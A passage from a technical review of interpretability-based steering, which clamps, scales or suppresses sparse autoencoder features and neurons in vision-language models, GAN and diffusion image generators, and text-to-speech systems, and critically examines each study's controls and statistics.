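Zheng and colleagues instead weaken the neurons, update which ones they include, and adjust the intervention using feedback. This adaptive masking lowered performance more steadily than conventional methods did, but it may be a less demanding test. If the feedback is the drop in performance itself, the procedure searches for a drop and might find one for unrelated neurons too. Before treating a steady decline as evidence that the selected neurons are specific to an emotion, researchers would need to apply the same adaptive masking to random neurons.

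## Clamping sparse autoencoder features in models that describe images

The value of a sparse autoencoder feature, unlike a gate value, multiplies one fixed direction, so clamping it to a higher value always pushes the activations the same way. Vision-language models, which write text about an input image, are convenient for testing such clamps because it is easy to check whether a description mentions an object that isn't in the picture.

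### Training the autoencoder

For an activation vector x, the encoder computes M feature values f, and the decoder uses them to compute the reconstruction x̂:

f = σ(W(x − b))

x̂ = b + f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + … + f_M u_M

Training adjusts the matrix W, the vector b and one direction u_i for each feature, while the original model stays fixed. In the simplest version, σ sets negative values to zero, and training minimises

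‖x − x̂‖² + β(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

A larger β leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

Many newer autoencoders drop the second term and control the number of active features directly, by keeping only the K largest feature values and setting the rest to zero. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders of this kind on CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. Many vision-language models use CLIP's image half as their vision encoder. Pach and colleagues also required the first 6.25% of the features to reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first 18.75%, and so on, which encourages broad features to come first.

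Even a good autoencoder misses part of the original vector. For CLIP's last layer, the autoencoder explained 31.3% of the variance in the activations with one active feature, 66.8% with 20 and 74.9% with 50. Pach and colleagues chose 20 because features became less specific to one concept as more were active.

To measure that specificity, they scored each feature by how similar the images that activate it are to one another. In a study with 1,000 questions about which of two sets of images was more focused, people agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. The best single coordinate of CLIP's activations scored 0.01, while the best feature of an autoencoder no wider than the original layer scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of autoencoder. The CLIP coordinates come from the residual stream and the final projection, so the comparison doesn't show that features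 are more specific than neurons inside an MLP, which are more likely than those coordinates to represent single concepts.

### Writing a changed feature back into the model

Suppose researchers clamp feature k to the value c. If they pass the decoder's whole output to the next layer, the model receives

x′ = x̂ + (c − f_k)u_k

Adding back the part that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, x − x̂, gives

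x′ = x + (c − f_k)u_k

The second method changes the activations only along the feature's direction. For example, suppose the activations x are (2, 1), their reconstruction is (1.8, 0.6), and the feature has a value of 0.6 and the direction (0, 1). Clamping the feature to 3 gives (1.8, 3) with the first method and (2, 3.4) with the second. Clamping the feature to its existing value of 0.6 should change nothing, but the first method still turns (2, 1) into (1.8, 0.6).

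This error can be small. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) compared a version of CLIP with and without its activations passed through a published autoencoder, with no feature changed. The autoencoder lowered average accuracy from 57.5% to 56.6% on six image classification tests and from 71.1% to 69.5% on six that require finer distinctions. An intervention with a small effect therefore needs a comparison with the unchanged reconstruction as well as the original model.

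When feature k is inactive, clamping it to c adds c times its decoder vector u_k at every token, which is equivalent to steering with a fixed dense vector. Clamping can therefore insert a concept that isn't in the image, whereas scaling a feature, like scaling a neuron, can only strengthen a concept the model has already detected.

Features differ in their usual range, so c has to be chosen relative to some reference point. A clamp of 50 is ten times the maximum for a feature that never exceeds 5, but an ordinary value for one that often reaches 60. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic put features of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet on a common scale by clamping each one to a multiple of the highest value they had observed for it. This doesn't make the intervention safe, because any multiple above 1 is outside the observed range.

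### A clamped "sad" feature

Soon afterwards, Zhang, Shen and colleagues applied the method to LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a vision-language model, in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (2024). They trained an autoencoder with 131,072 features on layer 25 of its language model and replaced the layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction. When they asked "What is your feeling right now?", the model gave the usual neutral answer of an AI assistant. When they clamped a feature for sadness to a high value, it said it was sad.

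Zhang and colleagues chose emotion features by hand from the 30 to 100 that were most active on a suitable image. They picked other examples from a sweep over 5,000 features, so these examples show what clamping can do but not how often it works. Some of the features fit their labels only loosely. Clamping one that responded to pictures of chairs produced a story about a chairman, and clamping one for eating produced a story about a greedy man.

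Zhang and colleagues clamped 100 object features, one at a time, and asked the model what it saw in a plain white image. The answer changed for only 11 features. In another test, they clamped a single feature while the model answered 100 questions from HallusionBench, which tests whether models make false claims about images. Nine answers improved, two became worse and 89 stayed the same. If a changed answer were equally likely to be better or worse, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6.5% of the time.

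### Inserting and suppressing objects

Pach and colleagues intervened earlier in the model, in the vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B, without changing the language model. They set one feature to the same value α at every image token, decoded the result and passed the decoded activations on in place of the originals.

In one example, the model was given a white image and asked for a short love poem. When the value α of a "pencil" feature was low, the poem was about love and the colour white. As α rose, the poem took on attributes of a pencil. At the highest setting it was only about pencils, and both the requested theme of love and the white of the image were gone.

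Clamping an object's feature to a negative value can suppress the object in the model's description. Feature values in these autoencoders are normally zero or positive, so a negative clamp switches the feature off and also subtracts its direction from the activations. For a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board, the model first described the knives as wooden utensils and then stopped mentioning them, while still describing the board and the strawberries. Similarly, it described a laptop as a computer monitor before omitting it. These intermediate errors suggest that weak suppression may produce a false description instead of an incomplete one.

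Pach and colleagues also ran a larger test of insertion. They asked the model "What is shown on the image? Use exactly one word." and set α to 100 for one feature at a time. They then used CLIP to measure how similar the answer was to the 16 images that activated the feature most.

| Input and features | Unmodified | Clamped |
|---|---|---|
| White image, first 1,000 features | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 photographs, first 10 features | 0.211 | 0.263 |

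For reference, images paired with the correct class name scored 0.283 on average, and images paired with a random class name scored 0.185. Pach and colleagues report an improvement of about 22%, which is the rise for the white image relative to the unmodified score. The gains are about 48% and 53% of the difference between the two reference scores.

This is good evidence that a clamp moves the answer towards the chosen concept, even when a real photograph conflicts with that concept. However, the averages could be the same whether half the features had a large effect or all of them had a moderate one, so they don't show how many features worked. The features tested were also the first in the ordering, where training puts the broadest ones, and the test on photographs used only ten features. Because the answers were one word long, the tests could not reveal side effects on the rest of a description.

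### Replacing one label with another

The *Sparse CLIP* experiment combined suppression and insertion on 50,000 images. Qin and colleagues trained CLIP itself to produce sparse vectors, which avoided the reconstruction problem because no autoencoder was needed. To do this, they made CLIP's output 72 times as wide and set negative values to zero. The version they used for steering has 55,296 features, of which roughly 0.5% are active for a typical input. They then trained a vision-language model in which a small adapter passes these features to Llama 3.1 8B.

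Because CLIP learns from images and captions together, most of its sparse features respond to both. Researchers can therefore find the features for "dog" by running the word through CLIP's text encoder, without collecting pictures of dogs. For each image, Qin and colleagues set the top features for the true label to zero and those for a random other label to a chosen strength. They then asked the model for a short answer naming the main subject and measured how similar its text was to each label.

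Answers moved away from the true label and towards the new one. Changing one or two features at a strength of 2.0 worked well. At high strengths, changing more features quickly increased the number of corrupted answers, which Qin and colleagues identified by their abnormal length. Corrupted answers also moved away from the new label, so increasing the intervention eventually reduced control.

The move away from the true label is harder to interpret, because every trial zeroed one label's features and raised another's. The effect grew with the strength of the new features, which suggests that the new concept partly displaced the old one. A nonsensical answer is also far from the true label, so corruption can look like successful suppression. Zeroing the old features without raising any others would separate these effects. The length check is only a rough safeguard, since it misses answers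 that are short but wrong.

Training for sparsity did little harm to general performance. The sparse version matched ordinary CLIP on average over six classification tests, at 75.1%. Given a caption, it ranked the matching image first 41.8% of the time, compared with 45.5% for ordinary CLIP. Qin and colleagues suspect that sparse training makes the model focus on the main subject of an image, while these captions usually mention several things. If so, a test involving only the main subject suits the model particularly well, and control over a full description could be less precise.

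### Amplifying the features that noise disrupts

In *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*, Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations, meaning claims about objects that aren't in the picture. Their "neurons" are sparse autoencoder features of the vision encoder.

Lyu and colleagues first divided the features into two kinds. Ten of about 65,000 were among the 20 most active for every image and responded to general textures and areas of colour. The others were image-specific and responded to things like cats or grass. The researchers then set features of each kind to zero in LLaVA-1.5 and tested the model on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image.

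| Features set to zero | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.63% | 84.99% |
| Always active | 84.68% | 85.08% |
| Most active image-specific | 63.08% | 57.36% |
| Random, outside the top 20 | 84.31% | 84.65% |

The random features are a weak control. The autoencoder keeps only about 20 features active at a time, so most features outside the top 20 are probably inactive or nearly so, and setting them to zero changes little. The always-active features are a more useful comparison because they have large values and the model still worked without them.

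Lyu and colleagues conclude that disruption of image-specific features is the main cause of hallucinations. But the F1 score, which combines missed objects with false alarms, suggests that disrupting these features mainly made the model miss objects that were there. If half the questions have the answer "yes", as is standard for POPE, the two scores imply that the model's hit rate fell from 87% to 50%, while its false-alarm rate rose only from 18% to about 24%.

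Their method, Contrastive Neuron Steering, runs the vision encoder twice, once on the image and once on a copy with added noise. If f is a feature's value for the clean image and f̃ its value for the noisy one, the new value is

f′ = f + λ(f − f̃)

The method leaves the always-active features alone. Lyu and colleagues got the best results with λ = 1. At that setting, the method strengthens features that noise weakens, so one that falls from 4 to 1 in the noisy copy gets a value of 7. Features that noise doesn't change keep their values. Features that appear only in the noisy copy are subtracted, so one with a value of 3 there gets −3. The method resembles scaling more than clamping, since the change depends on how active the feature is in this image.

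The table gives accuracy on POPE questions about randomly chosen objects, and the share of captions that mention at least one object not in the image.

| Model | POPE, before | POPE, after | False captions, before | False captions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.63% | 87.76% | 55.1% | 51.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 83.27% | 86.28% | 50.4% | 47.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 84.23% | 87.18% | 30.2% | 29.2% |
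| InstructBLIP | 83.33% | 86.48% | 57.4% | 52.2% |
| Qwen-VL | 85.17% | 88.23% | 52.1% | 48.7% |

The improvement on POPE is more than a change in bias. By the same calculation as before, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hit rate rose from 87% to 89% and its false-alarm rate fell from 18% to 13%, which raises d′ from about 2.05 to 2.33. If the model had only become more likely to answer "no", its hit rate would have fallen.

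The gains in captions are modest, and half of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions still mention something that isn't there. On AMBER, another test of descriptions, the share of mentioned objects that were false fell from 7.8% to 7.1%, while the share of real objects that the model covered rose from 51.0% to 52.4%, so the model wasn't avoiding false objects by describing less. Scores on four general tests also rose slightly. For example, accuracy on VizWiz, which uses blind people's questions about their photographs, went from 50.00% to 50.92%. The method made each answer take 14% longer, and values of λ well above 1 made the results worse.

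This makes Contrastive Neuron Steering the best-tested of these interventions for side effects, but it doesn't let users choose a concept, because it amplifies whichever features noise disturbs in that image. Lyu and colleagues give only examples as evidence for steering a chosen concept. In one, the model called a black apple red because a feature for red strawberries was strongly active. Suppressing the strawberry feature or amplifying the apple features corrected the answer.

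### Combining two sets of features

Yunpeng Zhou (2026), in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether two interventions that are useful separately remain useful when combined, which matters for controlling two attributes at once. Zhou used an autoencoder with 32,768 features on layer 21 of Qwen3-VL-8B. The main test used computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes on a four-by-four grid, with seven types of question, such as counting and comparing positions.

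He selected two sets of features by their standardised difference in activity. The Pattern set separated one type of task from the others, and the Global set separated complex reasoning from plain captioning. To change a set S by a factor s, he added

Σ (s − 1) f_i u_i, summed over the features i in S,

to the activations at image tokens. By this formula, the reconstruction error stays out of the model. The Pattern set had a factor of 2. For both sets together he used 0.5, because this made the overall change about as large as the change from the Pattern set alone.

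| Test | Unmodified accuracy | Pattern set, factor 2 | Both sets, factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated shapes | 70.6% | +0.22 | −2.33 |
| NLVR2 (statements about pairs of photographs) | 89.5% | +2.54 | −6.29 |
| VSR (spatial relations) | 82.8% | +1.37 | −4.53 |
| SNLI-VE (whether an image supports a sentence) | 40.7% | −0.33 | −3.18 |
| CLEVR (questions about rendered scenes) | 53.2% | +1.53 | −2.68 |

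The Pattern set helped in four of the five tests, but combining it with the other set hurt in all five. The changes were equally large, so Zhou concludes that the harm came from the two sets interfering with each other rather than from a stronger intervention.

The scaling factors undermine that conclusion. By Zhou's formula, 2 doubles the features and 0.5 halves them, so the experiment compares strengthening one set with weakening two, which can have opposite effects even if the changes are the same size. Weakening features that the model relies on should lower accuracy, and the model seems to rely on these, since setting the Pattern set to zero changed 57.0% of its answers and setting both sets to zero changed 77.0%. Zhou also reports no results for the Global set alone, so there is little reason to call both sets useful.

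The experiments may not have followed the formula, either. A factor of 1 should leave the model unchanged, but in a series of tests at layer 10 it lowered accuracy by 16.0 points and changed 33.1% of the answers. This could happen if the model received the autoencoder's whole reconstruction, including its errors. The rest of the series fits that explanation, because accuracy was lowest at a factor of 0.2, where the features were weakest, and had largely recovered at a factor of 2. Zhou instead attributes the pattern to weak signals that the model amplifies as noise.

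The same error could account for many of the changed answers at layer 21. On the generated pictures, the combined sets changed 14.73% of answers, and sets with shuffled features changed the same percentage. Accuracy fell by 1.67 points with the real sets and 0.67 points with the shuffled ones. The choice of features therefore probably had some effect, but less than the comparison with the unmodified model suggests.

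Interference between the sets is still plausible. Zhou found a cosine of −0.33 between their average contributions to the activations, so they partly oppose each other. Two vectors of length 1 at that angle have a sum of length 1.16, compared with 1.41 if they were perpendicular. Some of the intended change would therefore cancel, but most would remain, whereas Zhou's explanation requires the combined signal to shrink almost to nothing. The small and inconsistent gains from amplifying all emotions' neurons at once in audio-language models would also fit some interference. A direct test would double each set alone and then both together, adjust the strengths so that all three changes are equally large, and include a run with a factor of 1 to measure the effect of the autoencoder itself.

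## Units and features changed in image and speech generators

Changing a few internal values in a generative model can directly remove an object from an image or raise the pitch of a voice. Researchers did this with image generators several years before they tried it with audio-language models.

### Trees and doors in generative adversarial networks

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), a different team from the one that studied translation neurons, studied generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN has a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a second network, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator learns to fool the second network. The generators in the study took no text prompt, and each produced one type of scene, such as churches or conference rooms.

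A unit in these generators is one channel of a convolutional layer. It has a separate value at each point of a coarse grid over the image, so researchers can change it in only one part of the image. The layer they changed most often has 512 units on an 8-by-8 grid. No second branch can reverse the effect of a unit's value, as can happen with a gate value.

To find units for trees, Bau and colleagues enlarged each unit's grid to the size of the image and marked where its value was high. They compared that region with the area a separate network had labelled "tree". The score is the area of overlap divided by the area covered by either region or both. If a unit's value is high over 30 pixels, the tree covers 40 and they share 20, the score is 20/50, or 0.40. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables.

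The units were tested with deactivation and with insertion, a form of fixed clamping that sets each unit to the average value it takes where the object appears. The effect is the object's area after insertion minus its area after deactivation, divided by its usual area. If trees usually cover 20% of the image, but 30% after insertion and 8% after deactivation, the effect is 1.1.

Bau and colleagues also used this effect to select units. They gave every unit a weight between 0 and 1 that controlled how strongly they changed it, then adjusted the weights to maximise the effect, with a penalty for large weights. They selected the 20 units with the highest weights. Changing these units removed more trees than changing the same number of units chosen by overlap. The emotion studies instead chose neurons by firing rate and tested their effect only afterwards.

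Deactivating a set of 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from conference rooms, depending on the set. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has never learned to make the scene without it.

In a later paper, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, the same group (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) deactivated the 20 units that best matched trees in a generator of church images. Across 10,000 images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The generator filled the gaps with walls and windows that the trees would have hidden. The evidence that other objects stayed the same is weaker than the evidence that the trees shrank, because it is mainly example images.

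Whether a door could be added to an image depended on the surroundings. Bau and colleagues clamped 20 door units to a high value at one grid point at a time. On a building, this often produced a door whose size and style suited the wall, especially where there was already a window. It almost never produced a door in the sky or on a tree.

The earlier paper traced the inserted signal through later layers. The same clamp changed those layers more near a building than near trees or sky, so the later layers suppressed some insertions and amplified others. This limits control, because a clamp can fix a unit's value without determining how the rest of the network responds. The same effect may also help explain why clamping object features in LLaVA-NeXT rarely changed the model's output for a plain white image.

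Deactivating units can also repair images. In about ten minutes, Bau and colleagues picked out the 20 units that were most active in images with visible flaws. Deactivating them lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 43.16 to 27.14, while deactivating 20 random units gave an FID of 43.17. A lower FID means that the statistics of the generated images are closer to those of real images. People found the repaired images more realistic than the originals in 72.4% of comparisons, against 49.9% for the random units. The test used images in which the faulty units were strongly active, so the average gain over all images would be smaller.

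### What changes at different denoising steps

Most recent text-to-image models are diffusion models. During training, the network sees images mixed with random noise,

y_t = √(1 − β_t) y₀ + √β_t ε

where y₀ is the original image (or a compressed version of it), ε is the noise and β_t is larger at noisier stages. The network learns to predict ε. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps, often 50. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, and cross-attention layers feed these into the network at every step.

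An intervention at a single step changes the partly finished image, and later steps can either build on the change or remove it as noise. If each later step removed 10% of the remaining change, a change made 20 steps before the end would shrink to 12% of its original size. The same change repeated at all 50 steps would add up to about ten times the size of a single change. Intervening at every step can therefore have a strong effect even when each change is small.

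The timing of an intervention also determines which attributes it can change. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on a text-to-image model and intervened at different stages of generation. They could control the image's composition in the early steps. By the middle steps the composition was settled, but they could still change the style. In the final steps they could alter only small details of texture. The features active during the first step predicted the final layout surprisingly well.

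An intervention meant to change the style of a scene but keep its layout should skip the early steps, when the layout is decided. An intervention meant to remove an object may come too late if it starts halfway through, because the object's place has already been set. Intervening at every step works for both purposes, but a change of style may then also alter the layout.

### Removing styles and objects with sparse features

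*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) intervened at every denoising step to stop Stable Diffusion from producing a chosen style or object. It trained one sparse autoencoder for styles and another for objects, each on the output of a different cross-attention block. Each block outputs a 16-by-16 grid of vectors with 1,280 numbers each, and the autoencoder processes each vector separately.

A feature's score for a concept at a given denoising step is its share of all feature activity in images with the concept, minus its share in images without it. For example, a feature that accounts for 4% of the activity in cartoon images and 0.1% in others scores 0.039 for cartoons. A feature that accounts for 5% in both scores zero, even though it is more active. The sets selected for objects contained only 1.9 features on average.

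Cywiński and Deja changed a selected feature only where its value f was above its average over a mixed set of images. There they replaced it with

f′ = γmf

where γ is a negative number and m is the feature's average value for the target concept. With γ = −1 and m = 2, a value of 3 becomes −6. Deactivation would lower the feature by 3, but this operation lowers it by 9, so it subtracts the concept's direction as well as switching the feature off. It is a form of scaling with a negative multiplier, and parts of the image where the feature is inactive stay unchanged. The method also adds back what the autoencoder can't reconstruct.

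The tests used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects. It supplies a version of Stable Diffusion trained on them and classifiers that recognise them. The table compares SAeUron with two methods that retrain the model, ESD and SalUn. "Removed" is the share of images in which the classifier didn't recognise the unwanted concept. The next column gives the classifier's accuracy on other concepts of the same kind, and the last gives its accuracy on the other kind, such as objects when the target is a style.

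| Target | Method | Removed | Same kind kept | Other kind kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | SAeUron | 96.76% | 98.70% | 98.10% |
| Style | ESD | 98.58% | 80.97% | 93.96% |
| Style | SalUn | 86.26% | 90.39% | 95.08% |
| Object | SAeUron | 84.23% | 90.05% | 76.78% |
| Object | ESD | 92.15% | 55.78% | 44.23% |
| Object | SalUn | 86.91% | 96.35% | 99.59% |

When erasing styles, SAeUron removed almost all of the target and left nearly everything else recognisable. It was less specific when erasing objects, as the classifier recognised the requested style in only 76.78% of images. The same classifier recognised the style in 99.59% of SalUn's images, so classifier error doesn't explain the lower score. Object features may carry some information about texture and colour, or the settings that remove an object may be strong enough to disturb the style.

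The two retention rates help keep ruined images from being counted as successes. General image quality was similar for the three methods, with an FID of 61.43 for SAeUron, 65.55 for ESD and 61.05 for SalUn.

Cywiński and Deja also removed six styles in sequence, and their method preserved more of the other content than competing methods did. It was also robust to prompts designed to bring a removed concept back. These results may be partly due to the benchmark, whose styles are distinct and whose concepts the autoencoders saw in training. Removal was less accurate for concepts that an autoencoder hadn't seen.

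In the same study, a simple classifier that used the same number of randomly chosen features recognised objects far better than chance, which suggests that information about objects is less concentrated than the tiny sets imply. Removing one or two features can therefore stop an object from appearing even if many others carry some information about it. *SAEmnesia* (2025) describes concepts in diffusion models as distributed and entangled, and uses supervised training to obtain features for specific concepts. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) instead trains patterns of feature activity to differ between concepts, without forcing each concept into a single feature.

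### Changing the prompt's representation

It is also possible to intervene before the denoising begins. Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the text encoder and left the image network alone. To steer with a concept, such as nudity, they run a phrase that describes it through the encoder and obtain its feature values z_C. They then add the decoded features to the representation x of the user's prompt:

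x′ = x + λW z_C

Here W holds the decoder's directions and λ sets the strength, with negative values for removal. The method shifts the features additively. The autoencoder never encodes the user's prompt, so the vectors added for a given phrase are the same for every prompt. Every denoising step uses the altered prompt.

The method uses sparse features to build those vectors, but the vectors themselves are dense. Comparing the method with subtracting the phrase's original representation, without the autoencoder, would show how much the sparse features contribute.

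In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of images with detectable nudity fell from 17.8% to 0.36% on a set of prompts that tend to produce unsafe images. On four sets of prompts designed to get around safety measures, the average fell from about 88% to 4.28%. Results on ordinary prompts got slightly worse, with FID rising from 16.71 to 18.67 and a score for how well images match their prompts falling from 31.3 to 30.8.

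A weak intervention removed most of the nudity. The share of images with nudity fell to 2.59% at λ = −0.1, 0.87% at −0.3 and 0.36% at −0.5. Users who can tolerate a few failures could therefore use a much weaker intervention, but Kim and Ghadiyaram report image quality for only one setting, so it is unclear whether this would produce better images.

Kim and Ghadiyaram also asked 22 people to compare steered and unsteered versions of 50 harmless images. The participants chose the steered version 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9%, and had no preference in the rest. The participants judged only visual quality, so an attractive steered image could do well even if its content had changed. Kim and Ghadiyaram note that strong steering can change objects' identity. For example, when they added winter to a picture of a tree and a bench, the bench changed style.

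The paper gives examples of adding attributes, such as making a car blue or turning a close-up of a dog into a full view. These examples show that the method can work, but not how often it does.

### Neurons in diffusion models

There is less evidence on diffusion models' own neurons. *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models* (2025) selected neurons that responded to particular concepts and found that the sets for different prompts overlapped heavily. It attributes the overlap to general neurons that help to produce any image, and removes these from the sets before training the remaining concept neurons on new images. Selecting emotion neurons by firing probability has the same problem. The paper retrains its neurons instead of scaling them during generation, so it provides evidence about how to select neurons but not about whether scaling them controls the output.

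*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) found that halving the key and value weights in cross-attention hardly affected the model's ability to draw a cat, while independently rotating each neuron's weights badly damaged image quality. The paper concludes that concepts depend more on the directions of the weights than on their size. This doesn't rule out control by scaling a small set of neurons, because halving all neurons keeps their proportions the same, while doubling 0.5% of them changes those proportions. The test also covers only one concept.

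The clearest overstated claim about where a model stores something concerns memorised images, which are training images that the model reproduces almost exactly. *Finding NeMo* (2024) set out to locate the neurons responsible for memorisation. *Finding DoRI* (2025) found that methods that prune the supposedly responsible weights either fail to remove memorised images or remove them but lower general image quality.

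*Finding DoRI* gives several reasons to doubt that a memorised image sits in one place:

- Text representations that trigger the same image are scattered widely, so blocking one trigger leaves others.
- Different triggers for the same image can produce different activations inside the network.
- Different pruning methods choose inconsistent sets of weights for the same image.

The last point resembles the low overlap between lists of emotion neurons, which matters less in practice because any list that works is enough to amplify an emotion. Removing a memorised image means preventing the model from producing it by any route, so a list that works for one prompt can fail for another. *Finding DoRI* reports that fine-tuning the model, without assuming that the memory is local, removes images more robustly.

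### Six features for an emotion in text-to-speech

Text-to-speech models offer a better chance of changing the voice while keeping the words, because the text is supplied as input. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* tested this in IndexTTS2, where a language model turns text into speech tokens and separate modules turn those tokens into sound. The autoencoder has 4,096 features, with 32 active at a time, and takes its input from the residual stream at layer 16 of the language model.

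The training data contained 56,000 recordings, one for each combination of 400 texts, seven emotions and 20 voices. To choose features for an emotion, the study compared neutral and emotional versions of the same sentence in the same voice. A feature counts as active in a sentence if it fires at any token, and its score is the share of emotional sentences in which it is active minus the share of neutral ones. The six highest-scoring features form the set for that emotion.

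This rule favours features that are absent from neutral speech. Suppose a sentence has 100 tokens and a feature fires independently at 1% of them in neutral speech and 10% in angry speech. It appears at least once in about 63% of neutral sentences and nearly all angry ones, so it scores 0.37. A feature that never fires in neutral speech and fires at 3% of tokens in angry speech scores 0.95, although its firing rates differ by less.

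All six features for anger had a perfect score of 1, so each was active in every angry sentence and no neutral one. The model takes the emotion from a reference recording, so a feature could get this score by responding to another difference between the angry and neutral references, such as loudness. The sets for anger, happiness and sadness shared no features.

The intervention adds the same constant α to all six features at every token. If d_j is the decoder direction of feature j, the residual stream changes by approximately

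α(d₁ + d₂ + … + d₆)

A positive α adds the emotion to neutral speech, and a negative α removes it from emotional speech.

The table compares the six selected features with six random ones. Emotion similarity is the cosine similarity, in emotion2vec's representation, between the speech and an average recording of the desired emotion. When the aim is to remove an emotion, the speech is compared with neutral speech instead. Speaker similarity compares the voice before and after the change.

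| Change | Emotion similarity, selected / random | Word error rate, selected / random | Speaker similarity, selected / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral to angry | 0.912 / 0.892 | 0.3% / 1.4% | 0.569 / 0.628 |
| Neutral to happy | 0.885 / 0.813 | 2.2% / 6.0% | 0.515 / 0.461 |
| Neutral to sad | 0.880 / 0.858 | 1.5% / 1.7% | 0.481 / 0.637 |
| Angry to neutral | 0.939 / 0.841 | 2.8% / 0.8% | 0.374 / 0.342 |
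| Happy to neutral | 0.924 / 0.886 | 2.31% / 2.14% | 0.301 / 0.343 |
| Sad to neutral | 0.941 / 0.939 | 0.80% / 0.77% | 0.441 / 0.427 |

The selected features had the higher emotion similarity every time, but the margin ranged from 0.098 for removing anger to 0.002 for removing sadness. Choosing features by the size of their activation or by token-level firing gave similarities to angry speech of 0.822 and 0.825, both lower than the score for random features in the table.

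The table lacks a row for unmodified speech, so the total gain in emotion is hard to judge. It also doesn't compare steering with IndexTTS2's built-in control by reference recording, the obvious alternative for someone who wants an angry voice. Spark-TTS, a different system, reached a similarity of 0.907 for sadness under ordinary instructions, compared with 0.880 for the steered model.

The conditions differed more clearly in the study's listening test. On a scale from 0 to 5, the selected features scored 3.22 for emotion and 3.49 for naturalness, while the random ones scored 1.82 and 3.22. Small differences in cosine similarity can evidently correspond to differences that people hear easily. A dense steering direction scored close to the selected features on both ratings.

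One selected feature raised average pitch from 168 to 191 Hz and increased loudness, with no clear change in duration. A single feature was enough to control happiness steadily, while anger and sadness responded better to six. Such features may represent parts of an emotional voice rather than the emotion itself. If so, changing them could also affect other emotions that share a high pitch, even though the feature sets for different emotions don't overlap. The study doesn't report what happens when a set for one emotion is applied to speech that should express another.

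IndexTTS2 preserved the words much better than Qwen2.5-Omni did in voice conversion. This is weak evidence on whether features are better than neurons, because Qwen2.5-Omni has to understand a recording and write the sentence again, whereas IndexTTS2 receives the correct text. IndexTTS2's lower error rate is also better evidence of clear speech, because it comes from a speech recogniser's transcript of the audio itself.

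Steering had a similar effect in LLaSA, another text-to-speech model, where increasing the strength moved the speech steadily towards anger, the only emotion tested there. A larger autoencoder for IndexTTS2, with 10,240 features, reconstructed the activations more accurately but spread emotion over more features, so the number of features needed depends on the autoencoder as well as the speech model.

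### Collateral damage in images and speech

The main image tests don't measure whether an intervention preserves a subject's identity, as speaker similarity does for voices. Many different images can match a prompt such as "a dog in a park". If an intervention replaces one dog with another, the new image may match the prompt equally well and leave FID unchanged, even though a user who wanted to edit the first image would consider it a failure. Speech tests also detect changes in wording, because a spoken sentence has a reference text and any changed word counts as an error.

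A better way to measure unintended changes would be to generate images with and without the intervention from the same prompt and starting noise, then compare them outside the area of the target object. Even then, some other parts of the image have to change, because when a tree disappears, something must appear behind it. Speaker similarity can also count part of the intended effect as damage. For example, raising the pitch makes a voice sound more excited but less like the original.

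The main image results also concern removing a concept, which is easier to do by accident than adding one. Blurring a picture can remove any recognisable cartoon style, but damaging speech doesn't automatically make it sound happy. Retention rates and random controls are therefore especially important for images. Cywiński and Deja measure the effect on other styles and objects, but their main removal results don't include random features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* does include them, though it doesn't report the effect on other emotions.

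## Small neuron sets compared with dense steering directions

A dense steering direction changes a whole hidden state, so it can include contributions from attention and from neurons that no selector ranked highly. Amplifying a small set of neurons should have roughly the same effect as the dense direction if the set carries most of an attribute, but should miss some of that effect if it carries only part.

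Researchers could calculate how large that part is. Let v be the difference between a model's average hidden states for fearful and neutral pictures, measured at the last token of a fixed prompt. Every layer adds its updates to the residual stream, so v is the sum of the differences in all the earlier attention updates and neuron contributions. The share of v that comes from a neuron set S is

Σ Δa_n (w_n · v) / ‖v‖², summed over the neurons n in S,

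where Δa_n is the difference in the neuron's average product gv between fearful and neutral pictures, and w_n is its column in the output matrix. For example, if v has a length of 40 and the set's combined contribution extends 6 along it, the share is 15%. Such a set could pass every test of specificity while other components supply the remaining 85%.

### Fear neurons and a fear direction on photographs

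*FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou's fear study, recorded the averages needed for this calculation but compared the neurons and the dense direction by their effects on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which labelled photographs as happy, sad, fearful or neutral. Setting 256 fear neurons to zero lowered the model's accuracy by 12.9 percentage points on fearful images and by an average of 0.5 points on the others.

Those figures correspond to nine fearful images and one other image, out of 70 test images of each kind. Zhou's specificity index, the ratio of the two changes, is 27 for fear, but this value depends on that one other image. The index was 18 for happiness (six happy images and one other) and 3 for sadness (four sad images and four others).

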